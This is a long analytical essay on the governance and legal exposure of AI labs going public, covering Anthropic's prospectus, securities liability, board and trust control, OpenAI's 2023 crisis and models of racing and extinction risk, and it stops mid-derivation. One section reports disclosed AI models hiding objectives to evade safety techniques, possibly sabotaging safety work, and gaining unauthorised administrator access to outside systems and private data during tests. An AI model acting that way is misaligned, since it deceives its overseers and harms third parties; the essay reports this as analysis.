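The 1995 protection doesn't cover forecasts a company makes in its initial public offering. Congress left these forecasts out because a company new to the market has no public record that investors can use to judge its predictions. The protection also applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, so it never covered what Anthropic or OpenAI told investors in private funding rounds.

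A prospectus also carries stricter liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for a materially false or misleading statement even if everyone involved was honest and careful. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares, however, can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly.

Suppose Anthropic's prospectus contained such a statement, the company sold shares at $83, and the price fell to $50 when the truth came out. A buyer who paid $83 could claim $33 a share. One who paid $111.50 on the first day could also claim only $33, because damages exclude anything paid above the offer price. If the owners of all 980 million shares claimed, the total would be about $32 billion. Anthropic could reduce that total by proving that part of the fall had other causes.

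Companies still have some protection for forecasts in a prospectus, because judges had developed a similar rule before Congress acted. The best-known case concerns the Taj Mahal, a casino in Atlantic City that Donald Trump financed with $675 million of bonds in 1988. The prospectus contained a forecast that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but the casino did not. An appeals court dismissed the bondholders' case in 1993 because the prospectus also contained detailed warnings that the casino might not earn enough.

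In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. A company that says "We believe our AI is safe" might therefore mislead investors if its own tests had just shown the opposite.

Risk warnings can also mislead. In 2019, Facebook paid the SEC $100 million for telling investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew someone already had. Since then, lawyers have had good reason to write that a problem has occurred and may recur, rather than only that it may occur.

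### Penalties for false claims about AI

Most American cases over exaggerated AI claims concern the third version of the statement. The table includes one criminal conviction and several settlements, in which companies usually neither admit nor deny the SEC's findings.

| Company and date | The claim | The truth, according to the authorities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to pick investments | It had not used the data this way | $225,000 penalty |
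| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient, charged September 2024 | Its AI had found advertising fraud in customers' data | It had not analysed the data, and staff made up the reports | Former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison |
| Presto, January 2025 | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | Most orders needed human help, and early units used another company's technology | Order to stop, but no penalty |
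| Nate, April 2025 | Its shopping app completed purchases with AI | Contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand | Founder charged with two counts of fraud, each carrying up to 20 years |
| Morocoin and others, December 2025 | Investment clubs offered tips generated by AI, to use on supposed trading platforms | The platforms were fake and no trading took place | SEC lawsuit over at least $14 million of investors' money |

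Kubient reported false revenue in the documents for its 2020 initial public offering. Nate was still private and had raised more than $42 million from professional investors. The SEC did not fine Presto, partly because the company was in financial trouble.

Each of these cases depended on facts that investigators could check. They could count the orders Presto's staff had entered or ask Nate's contractors what work they did. To prove that a forecast of AGI was fraudulent, they would need evidence that the speaker didn't believe it, and most people who predict AGI seem to be sincere. Shareholders also have at most five years to sue under Rule 10b-5 and three under Section 11, so both deadlines will pass before a promise of AGI within ten years can be proved wrong.

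Companies can also defeat lawsuits over grand forecasts about real products. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over Elon Musk's and Tesla's statements about self-driving cars. She found that some of the statements concerned future plans, and that the shareholders had not shown the others to be knowingly false.

The law therefore gives companies a reason to be precise about their accounts and vague about AGI. It probably does little to restrain sweeping narratives about AI, but it makes inventing sales or product tests to support them dangerous.

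### What Anthropic promised and warned of

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 opens with a narrative about transformative AI. The company calls AI one of "the most consequential technologies in human history", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It believes AI will change every sector of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did. It also says that AI, if managed well, "could" greatly speed up economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach.

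Shareholders would find it very hard to sue over these promises, even without the 1995 protection. The first is vague praise, the second is an opinion, and the third depends on a condition. None includes a date or a number. The revenue figures in the same document, by contrast, expose Anthropic to strict liability.

Anthropic worded its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" just as carefully. It reported that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks if its developers and users lack appropriate safeguards. In that sentence, Anthropic didn't state whether its management shares the concerns or how likely such a disaster is.

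Anthropic warns more directly about its own models. Nolan reports that the models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that Anthropic may therefore become worse at measuring how well they follow human intentions. The models also write much of the company's code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could sabotage the work meant to control it or plant weaknesses in its successors. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a warning that flaws could build up from one version of Claude to the next and be hard to find.

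*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

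Anthropic also told investors that a catastrophe could be too large for any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". The losses could also fall on people who aren't shareholders. If an accident caused $1 trillion of damage and Anthropic could pay $200 billion before going bankrupt, victims or taxpayers would bear the other $800 billion.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic lists such harms only as possible costs to itself. He and the charity Oxfam keep a register of 103 AI risks, and he found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He proposes a second document for the public, a "Public Risk Statement". His complaint is really about the law, which requires a prospectus to inform potential investors, so even an enormous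 harm doesn't belong in one if it never costs the company anything.

### Purpose before profit

Anthropic says on the cover of its prospectus that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and against its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A special trust and several classes of shares are meant to protect this purpose.

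The disclosure is stronger than Google's "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in its 2004 prospectus but did not bind the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis as arguing that directors at Twitter who distrusted Elon Musk still had to accept his 2022 offer because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have weighed the public's interest.

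But directors who must balance these interests can still decide how much weight to give each. If delaying a model for three months would make it safer but cost Anthropic $5 billion in sales, its directors could defend either choice. Experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when that benefit becomes costly.

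The statement protects Anthropic against investors who later complain that it gave up profits for safety, because it told them it might. It does little to help investors who bought shares hoping the company would do so. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that the public benefit duty could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, as one would expect it to if its managers shared that worry.

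### SpaceX's version

SpaceX, which merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, filed for its first public share sale that May. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it offered about 556 million shares at $135 each, or $75 billion in total. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a valuation of $1.75 trillion after losing $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. The unit containing xAI and the social network X took in only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026.

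According to Rubble Villager (2026), a pseudonymous writer on a cryptocurrency news site, SpaceX supported this valuation by claiming a potential market of more than $28 trillion, nearly as much as the American economy produces in a year. SpaceX also warned that such estimates are "inherently uncertain and imprecise" and that investors should not rely on them too much. As with the Taj Mahal, the attractive figure and the warning appeared in the same document.

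SpaceX's *S-1/A#1* describes the company's AI business as at a "relatively early stage". Its summary of the main risks covers regulation, shortages of chips and power, and plans, including AI data centres in orbit, that need "technologies that do not exist". Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, also found frank disclosures about the legal risks of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

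In the summary, SpaceX does not warn that AI might threaten humanity, although Musk has put the chance of that at 10 to 20 per cent. It does warn that its bylaws require shareholders to take certain disputes to arbitration, which could make them harder or more expensive to pursue. The company thus relies both on telling shareholders what could go wrong and on limiting how they can sue.

### Candour, protection or advertising

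Mills calls Anthropic's filing "an unusually candid warning". The details of the hacking incidents are better evidence of candour than the filing's length, because they embarrass the company and might worry customers. The risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's 2012 prospectus, but much of that length reflects modern legal habits. The quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words in its own risk section, although it had no threat to humanity to disclose.

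The law explains much of the rest of what Anthropic's prospectus says about risk. Facebook was fined for describing a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened, and Anthropic avoided this by writing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The company must also keep the document up to date, and Rijo reports that within a week it added a warning that AI might soon speed up its own research dramatically. Anthropic's leaders had publicly warned about existential risk for years, so leaving the subject out of the prospectus would have been rash.

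Legal protection can't be the whole explanation. Musk has also warned about extinction for years, yet SpaceX's lawyers did not list it among the company's main risks, though SpaceX also sells rockets and internet access, so its shares depend less on AI. The warnings that protect Anthropic from shareholders may also hurt it in other lawsuits. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's admission that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A person injured by a model could cite those statements to show that the company foresaw the danger.

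The advertising explanation fits Anthropic's speeches and essays better than its prospectus. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that for five years talking about existential risk had little downside for the company, because it set Anthropic apart as the lab that cared about safety. In a prospectus, Anthropic could be held liable for the same words. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude can help people who want to build biological weapons, and a reader could still take that as a sign of the model's power. But Anthropic put its promises at the front, in its own voice, and attributed the fear of extinction to unnamed people many pages later.

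Mowshowitz objects to this use of the passive voice, as well as to how little the prospectus says about existential risk. He writes that Anthropic treats controlling its models as a mostly routine problem and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Nolan's reporting offers some support for his criticism. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, a far more alarming warning than the prospectus's statement that some people have concerns.

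Amodei's estimate would be material by ordinary arithmetic. Courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its size. If a buyer has a 10 to 25 per cent chance of losing the full value of an $83 share, the expected loss is between $8 and $21, or somewhat less if the disaster is decades away. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that comes to between $150 billion and $375 billion. A blunter warning might still not have lowered the price much, because extinction would wipe out every other investment too, so a buyer couldn't avoid the loss by choosing a different share.

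## What boards can check and who can overrule them

A company's board of directors, which shareholders normally elect, is responsible for guarding against the risks that a prospectus only discloses to investors. Directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest contracts and share sales, and monitor risks that could ruin the business. They don't run the company from day to day, and most of their information comes from the managers they are supposed to supervise.

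### How judges treat a bold bet

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, like most large American corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Judges there start with the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that a decision would serve the company. Shareholders who sue must disprove at least one of these.

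Suppose a board approves $100 billion of data centres after studying a forecast and questioning the finance chief about it. Two years later, half the buildings stand empty. If shareholders sue the directors, they will almost certainly lose, because the judge will examine how the directors made the decision, not whether it turned out well. The shareholders would have a better chance if a director secretly owned part of the construction company, or if the board had approved the plan in ten minutes without reading it.

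Directors rarely pay damages even for careless decisions. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, liable for agreeing to sell the company after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. The state's legislature responded the next year by allowing companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies now do so.

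The usual defence of this leniency is that shareholders can spread their money over many companies and want each one to take good risks, which directors would refuse if a failed bet could bankrupt them personally. This reasoning applies better to building a data centre than to releasing a dangerous model, because the people a model harms may not own any shares.

Directors also have a duty to monitor serious risks, called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company of that name. They breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting such risks to them, or if they knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. The judge in that case thought a claim for breach of this duty was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

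Some shareholders have made progress in suing directors for failing to oversee safety. Three people died in 2015 after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, whose board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. Delaware's Supreme Court let a lawsuit against the directors go ahead in 2019, because safe food was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Boeing's directors faced a similar case after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, and settled it for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

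Judges have been unwilling to extend directors' duty of oversight to ordinary business risk. In 2009, one rejected a claim that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in American mortgages. An AI lab's directors could therefore spend far too much on computing power with little personal legal risk, but they would face more risk if they never asked about the safety of the models.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so it has at least set up a system for overseeing risk. Its directors also know about the four incidents of unauthorised access that the company disclosed, and would find it hard to justify ignoring another. But successful lawsuits over directors' failure to oversee risk have mostly involved companies that broke specific laws or safety rules, and few such rules apply to advanced AI.

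Public benefit corporations give directors even more freedom. Delaware law protects directors' decisions about how to balance profit against the public interest if the directors were informed, had no personal stake, and chose something a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, so someone injured by a model has no such right. At a listed company, shareholders need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. For Anthropic, that is about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company created a separate trust partly because the law lets directors consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public.

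### When investors back one person

Dismissing the chief executive is a board's strongest power, but using it becomes very expensive when investors think only he can deliver the company's vision. The company in the earlier valuation example is worth $566 billion when investors give its vision a 10 per cent chance of success. If they think the chance would fall to 5 per cent without its founder as chief executive, dismissing him would immediately cost shareholders $183 billion. To justify doing so, a director who suspects him of misleading the board would have to believe that keeping him would be worse than that loss.

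Directors also find it hard to check the founder's forecasts. They can hire an outside adviser, but the adviser knows less than the founder about the lab's unreleased models. A founder who says the next model will triple sales can answer most doubts with test results that only his staff have seen. Enron's directors also depended on their managers for information, but Enron's accounts described deals that had already happened.

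Elon Musk has used his vision of Tesla as an AI and robotics company to demand control of it. He wrote in January 2024 that he would rather build AI and robotics products elsewhere unless he had about 25 per cent of Tesla's votes. In 2025 its directors offered him shares worth up to about $1 trillion if the company reached a value of $8.5 trillion and met targets such as delivering a million robots. The board's chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders that Tesla might lose him if they rejected the offer. They approved it with more than 75 per cent of the votes.

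Those shareholders were relying on Musk's record as well as the vision, since he had already met every target in his 2018 pay package. A Delaware judge cancelled that package in January 2024 after finding that directors with close ties to Musk had barely negotiated with him. The state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025, ruling that cancelling it was too extreme a remedy. By then Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas.

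More founders now secure control when their company lists, by keeping shares with extra votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of American listings in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. The figures also show that, since 1980, technology companies with several classes of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause, since the founders of the most promising companies are best able to insist on it.

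### Meta's permanent majority

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg doesn't need to persuade other shareholders at all. Cory Weinberg of The Information wrote in August 2026 that he controls more than half the votes with less than 15 per cent of the shares. Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each. If a founder owns a fraction x of a company, all of it in such shares, and everyone else has one vote per share, his part of the vote is

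v = 10x / (10x + 1 − x)

With 13 per cent of the shares, the founder in the example has about 60 per cent of the votes. He keeps a majority as long as he owns more than one-eleventh of the shares. This also lets him raise money for AI by issuing new shares without giving up control. KSL reported in October 2026 that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for its AI expansion. If the company in the example issued 10 per cent more shares, all of them ordinary ones, the founder would still have 57 per cent of the votes.

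In 2024 a request for Meta to report on misinformation from generative AI received about 17 per cent of the shareholder vote. If Zuckerberg's votes all went against it, at least two fifths of the other votes were in favour. His control may not have decided the result, because a request for more openness about AI at Apple, where nobody has extra votes, also failed that year, with 37.5 per cent. Boards are usually free to ignore such requests even when they pass.

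Shareholders have better grounds for complaint about child safety. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve child safety concerns, after resisting activist shareholders who had raised the subject at annual meetings for years. Those shareholders could not make the company act, though nobody can know whether listening to them would have avoided the payment.

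The courts have been a modest check. Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors for failing to make Facebook keep a privacy agreement with the government. The directors settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial. The case had a good chance of succeeding partly because the agreement was binding and Facebook had already paid a $5 billion fine over it. A lawsuit over $145 billion of spending on AI would have no similar agreement or fine to rely on.

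The share price can still restrain Zuckerberg. In October 2022, when Meta's shares had lost most of their value, the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking the company to cut staff costs by a fifth, reduce capital expenditure and limit spending on the virtual world it was building to $5 billion a year. Within weeks Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people, and capital expenditure fell in 2023. Investors got these savings in the parts of the business he cared less about, while the division building the virtual world lost $16 billion in 2023, more than the year before.

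Zuckerberg has controlled Meta since well before it listed in 2012, so his power didn't come from a story about superintelligence. But because of that control, the story had to convince only him. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, could warn him about the financial danger but couldn't stop him.

### OpenAI, November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's directors belonged to a nonprofit, so neither Microsoft nor any other investor could vote them out. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and on Friday 17 November four of its six directors used it to remove Sam Altman. They also took the chairmanship away from Greg Brockman, who then resigned. The board told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him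 were leaving.

OpenAI's directors had badly misjudged who else could hurt the company. Microsoft, which supplied most of its computing power, learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. The following Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who joined them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it.

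Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. An employee who planned to sell $1 million of shares stood to lose most of it if OpenAI fell apart, and getting Altman back was the obvious way to save the sale. Money can't explain every signature, since many of the staff admired him and some may have signed because everyone around them had. The investors also pressed for his return, although OpenAI had advised them to think of their money as a donation.

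The directors and the employees both appealed to OpenAI's mission. Helen Toner, a director, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. In principle she was right, since the charter put humanity before the business. But most employees thought the mission depended on OpenAI, and that OpenAI depended on Altman. The directors barely tried to explain themselves, though an explanation might have won over more employees.

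There is little evidence that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman to stop dangerous AI. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board and reported in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

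Later statements by the people involved suggest the quarrel was closely related to oversight, though not necessarily to any particular danger. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". If they were right, the board couldn't rely on what its chief executive told it, so it couldn't judge whether OpenAI was safe. Altman's supporters dispute this account, and Stokel-Walker describes the causes as still contested.

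### OpenAI's safety committee

Since the 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee has been able to stop a release. Stopping a release is easier than dismissing Altman as chief executive was in 2023. If a new model would raise OpenAI's $50 billion annual revenue by a tenth, a month's delay would cost about $400 million, whereas dismissing Altman put an $86 billion company at risk. Employees are also less likely to threaten to resign over a month's delay.

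In November 2025, the chair of the four-member committee, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, confirmed to the Associated Press that it could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the model was safer. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI has published no example of the committee blocking a release or of the foundation removing a director over safety.

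The committee may have influenced decisions anyway. A manager who expects the committee to reject a model will test it more before submitting it. But outsiders won't hear about that testing, so they can't distinguish this committee from one that approves everything. They would learn more if OpenAI published the number of releases the committee had reviewed and delayed.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

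Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, three years before the attempt to remove Altman. They created the Long-Term Benefit Trust as their own check on commercial pressure. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim instead of making money for particular people. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. It now has the right to elect four of seven.

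The trustees own no shares in Anthropic. Weinberg reported that the company pays them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and that they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. When Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in June 2026, Anthropic called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

Before its listing, Anthropic gave a company owned by its seven founders a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. The share pays no dividends, and selling more stock to the public doesn't reduce its voting power. According to Lichtenberg, each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and the seven founders' ordinary shares together make up roughly a tenth of Anthropic. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per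 cent of their equity, which they can do without losing their voting majority.

| Who | What they control | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Has no say in daily management or strategy |
| Founders | 50.1% of general votes, and so normally the other three directors | Lose the share after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the group |
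| Employees | Votes on a few specified matters | Have no general vote |
| Public shareholders | Up to 49.9% of general votes | Decide only if the founders can't agree |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | Large stakes, mainly without votes | Amazon's stake can't exceed 12% |

Four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share. If the founders can't form a majority, its votes follow those of the ordinary shares, so a split among them would give public shareholders real power. The share disappears only after at least five founders have left. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, which KSL compares to the US Senate. Someone who bought most of Anthropic's ordinary shares at that point would have to wait years to replace the directors those shares elect, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

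The founders justify this by describing themselves in the prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This repeats the Tesla argument that the future depends on particular people, but Anthropic applies it to seven people and to safety as well as profit. The company also warns that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt shareholders financially. Investors bought the shares anyway, perhaps because they trusted the founders or expected them never to give up much profit.

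### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's independence is harder to assess because the trust agreement was secret for most of the trust's existence. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block major decisions, on terms Anthropic had not disclosed. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) found that the prospectus denies the trustees authority over strategy or daily management. Both descriptions could be right if the trust blocks decisions only through the directors it chooses.

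An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Shortly before the listing, the pseudonymous writer loops read the company's certificate of incorporation and found no way to convert the trust's special share without the trust's consent (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Any other way to remove the trust would therefore have to be in the unpublished agreement. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

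If he is right, the trust is most secure when Anthropic's staff agree with it. OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly sided with their chief executive in 2023, when they had shares to sell. Anthropic's employees might act differently, since many joined because they were worried about AI. But they own shares too, which would probably lose value if the trust tried to remove Dario Amodei.

An empty seat can weaken the trust without anyone overruling it. Its appointees held four of the seven board seats after Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026. Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Until the trust filled the seat, it lacked the majority it had the right to appoint. Amodei, the chief executive, could break ties, so he could have had the deciding vote in a dispute with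 the trust's directors.

### Stopping a release or a contract

Suppose Amodei wants to release a model before a competitor does, and the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, want to wait three months. Both hold seats that the trust fills. If the trust's other two appointees agree with them, they win four to three on a full board. If either sides with the founders instead, the company releases the model.

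The trustees could then replace the director who disagreed with them, but only if they learned of the dispute in time. Anthropic must warn the trust before it takes certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Neither loops nor Popular AI mentions a similar warning before an ordinary release. Trustees who attend board meetings would probably hear of a serious disagreement, but only if managers had brought it to the board.

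The founders' 50.1 per cent doesn't let them order the board to release the model, because shareholders elect directors but don't manage the company. They have more direct influence through the positions they hold. Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela is president and chair of the board. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchange rules usually require that committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power makes it a "controlled company".

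Funding could also put pressure on the four directors. Google has no ordinary vote at Anthropic, but it can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. If a three-month delay caused Anthropic to miss a target, the directors might have to choose between a safer model and money for computing power. The law would protect them if they chose safety, but Anthropic could still lose the funding.

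The same four directors could refuse a new computing contract, but they can do much less about those Anthropic has already signed. A director who doubts a sales forecast has to object before the company signs, when there is the least evidence against the forecast. If sales later disappoint, the contract will already be binding, and more growth may look like the only way to pay for it.

### Looking for a decision that changed

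Technology companies rarely let people who own no shares choose a majority of their directors. OpenAI and Anthropic created bodies with this power because their founders believed that AI could be catastrophic and that profit might tempt them to ignore the danger. The safety narrative has therefore changed how these companies are organised, but there is much less evidence that the bodies have changed what the companies do.

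In an older and discouraging example, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board to oversee the use of its technology when Google bought the company in 2014. Google never published the names of the board's members. DeepMind then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give it more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. The founders had their greatest bargaining power before the sale, after which Google controlled both the lab and its funding.

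Anthropic's trust has stronger rights than that ethics board had, but there is no public record of it delaying a model, rejecting a contract or removing a director. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The backgrounds of its four current trustees support his view, because none of them built a career in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first on the prospectus cover among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have. Besides Bernanke, the trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

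The missing record is only weak evidence that the trust does nothing. Anthropic's managers broadly share its stated purpose, so there may have been few disagreements, and boards seldom publish their arguments. A better test would be a case where the trust's directors and the founders wanted different things and a lot of money depended on the result. So far the trust has visibly used its power only to choose directors. In early October 2026, weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it had not filled the seat that Kreps left in May.

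## How arguments about rivals and mission change the risk a developer accepts

A director who can stop a release still has to decide how much risk justifies stopping it. Developers largely set their own risk tolerance, the amount of possible harm they will accept in pursuit of their aims. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, and he has continued to build it. Hardly anyone would defend such a risk for ordinary software profits. People who accept it usually argue that the benefits are enormous, that competitors would build the same systems anyway, or that a careful company should build them before a careless one does.

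### Weighing a vast benefit against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but might also end the world. The longer society runs it, the richer people become and the more likely they are to die. If g is the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction and T the number of years, then

spending per person = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

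where c₀ is what people spend today. Each further year brings more growth and more danger, and society should carry on until

v(c) = g / δ

Here v(c) is the value people place on a year of life divided by their annual spending. Jones estimates that Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000 and spend about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is roughly 6.

If growth is 10 per cent and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. Society should therefore start the AI, and stop it once people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 times their yearly spending. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value.

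Suppose first that every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's well-being. The value of life then rises slowly as people get richer, so society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction over that period.

If extra income loses its value faster, so that even infinite wealth would add only about a sixth to people's present well-being, v(c) is 7c − 1, with today's spending counted as 1. It reaches 10 when spending has risen by 57 per cent. Society should stop then, after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of only 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should never start under either assumption, because g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of 6 for v(c). Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the choice, so his model can't be used to judge whether the real risk is acceptable.

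In a second version, society takes the whole risk on the day it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. γ measures how fast extra income loses its value, and Jones's two earlier assumptions correspond to γ values of 1 and 2.

| | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Income becomes infinite | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
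| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make a large difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. In the last column, people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, which compensates for a substantial chance of dying at the start. With a γ of 2 or 3, people are therefore cautious about risking their lives for money, but much less cautious about risking them for medicine that extends life.

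If γ is 2, Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent is too high a risk to accept for growth alone, but acceptable if AI also doubles the human lifespan. This may be part of why AI developers talk so much about curing disease. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He also describes personal history that suggests he believes the argument. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

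But Jones compares adopting AI only with never adopting it. He acknowledges that this leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. On his figures, with a γ of 2 and the halved death rate, waiting a year before taking a 10 per cent risk is worthwhile if the wait brings the risk below about 9.5 per cent. In August 2025 *'The AI Dilemma'*, an extension of his model, corrected a coding error and also found that pausing first was best under some assumptions.

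Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people consider extinction much worse and would accept less risk. His calculation is for a society that weighs everyone's life, whereas a company's valuation includes only money. Poor people gain most from extra income, so they have the most reason to accept the risk. The founders and investors who make the decision are rich, so by Jones's reasoning they should be among the most cautious.

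### Rivals who would use the extra year

Waiting a year looks much worse if a competitor would use it to finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of such a race. It has n teams, and each has three relevant features:

- Capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Safety, s, which the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
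- Enmity, e, which measures how much it minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of its rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of a disaster. It stops cutting corners when the gain and the loss are equal, at se/μ = 1/2. Its rival reasons in the same way, so

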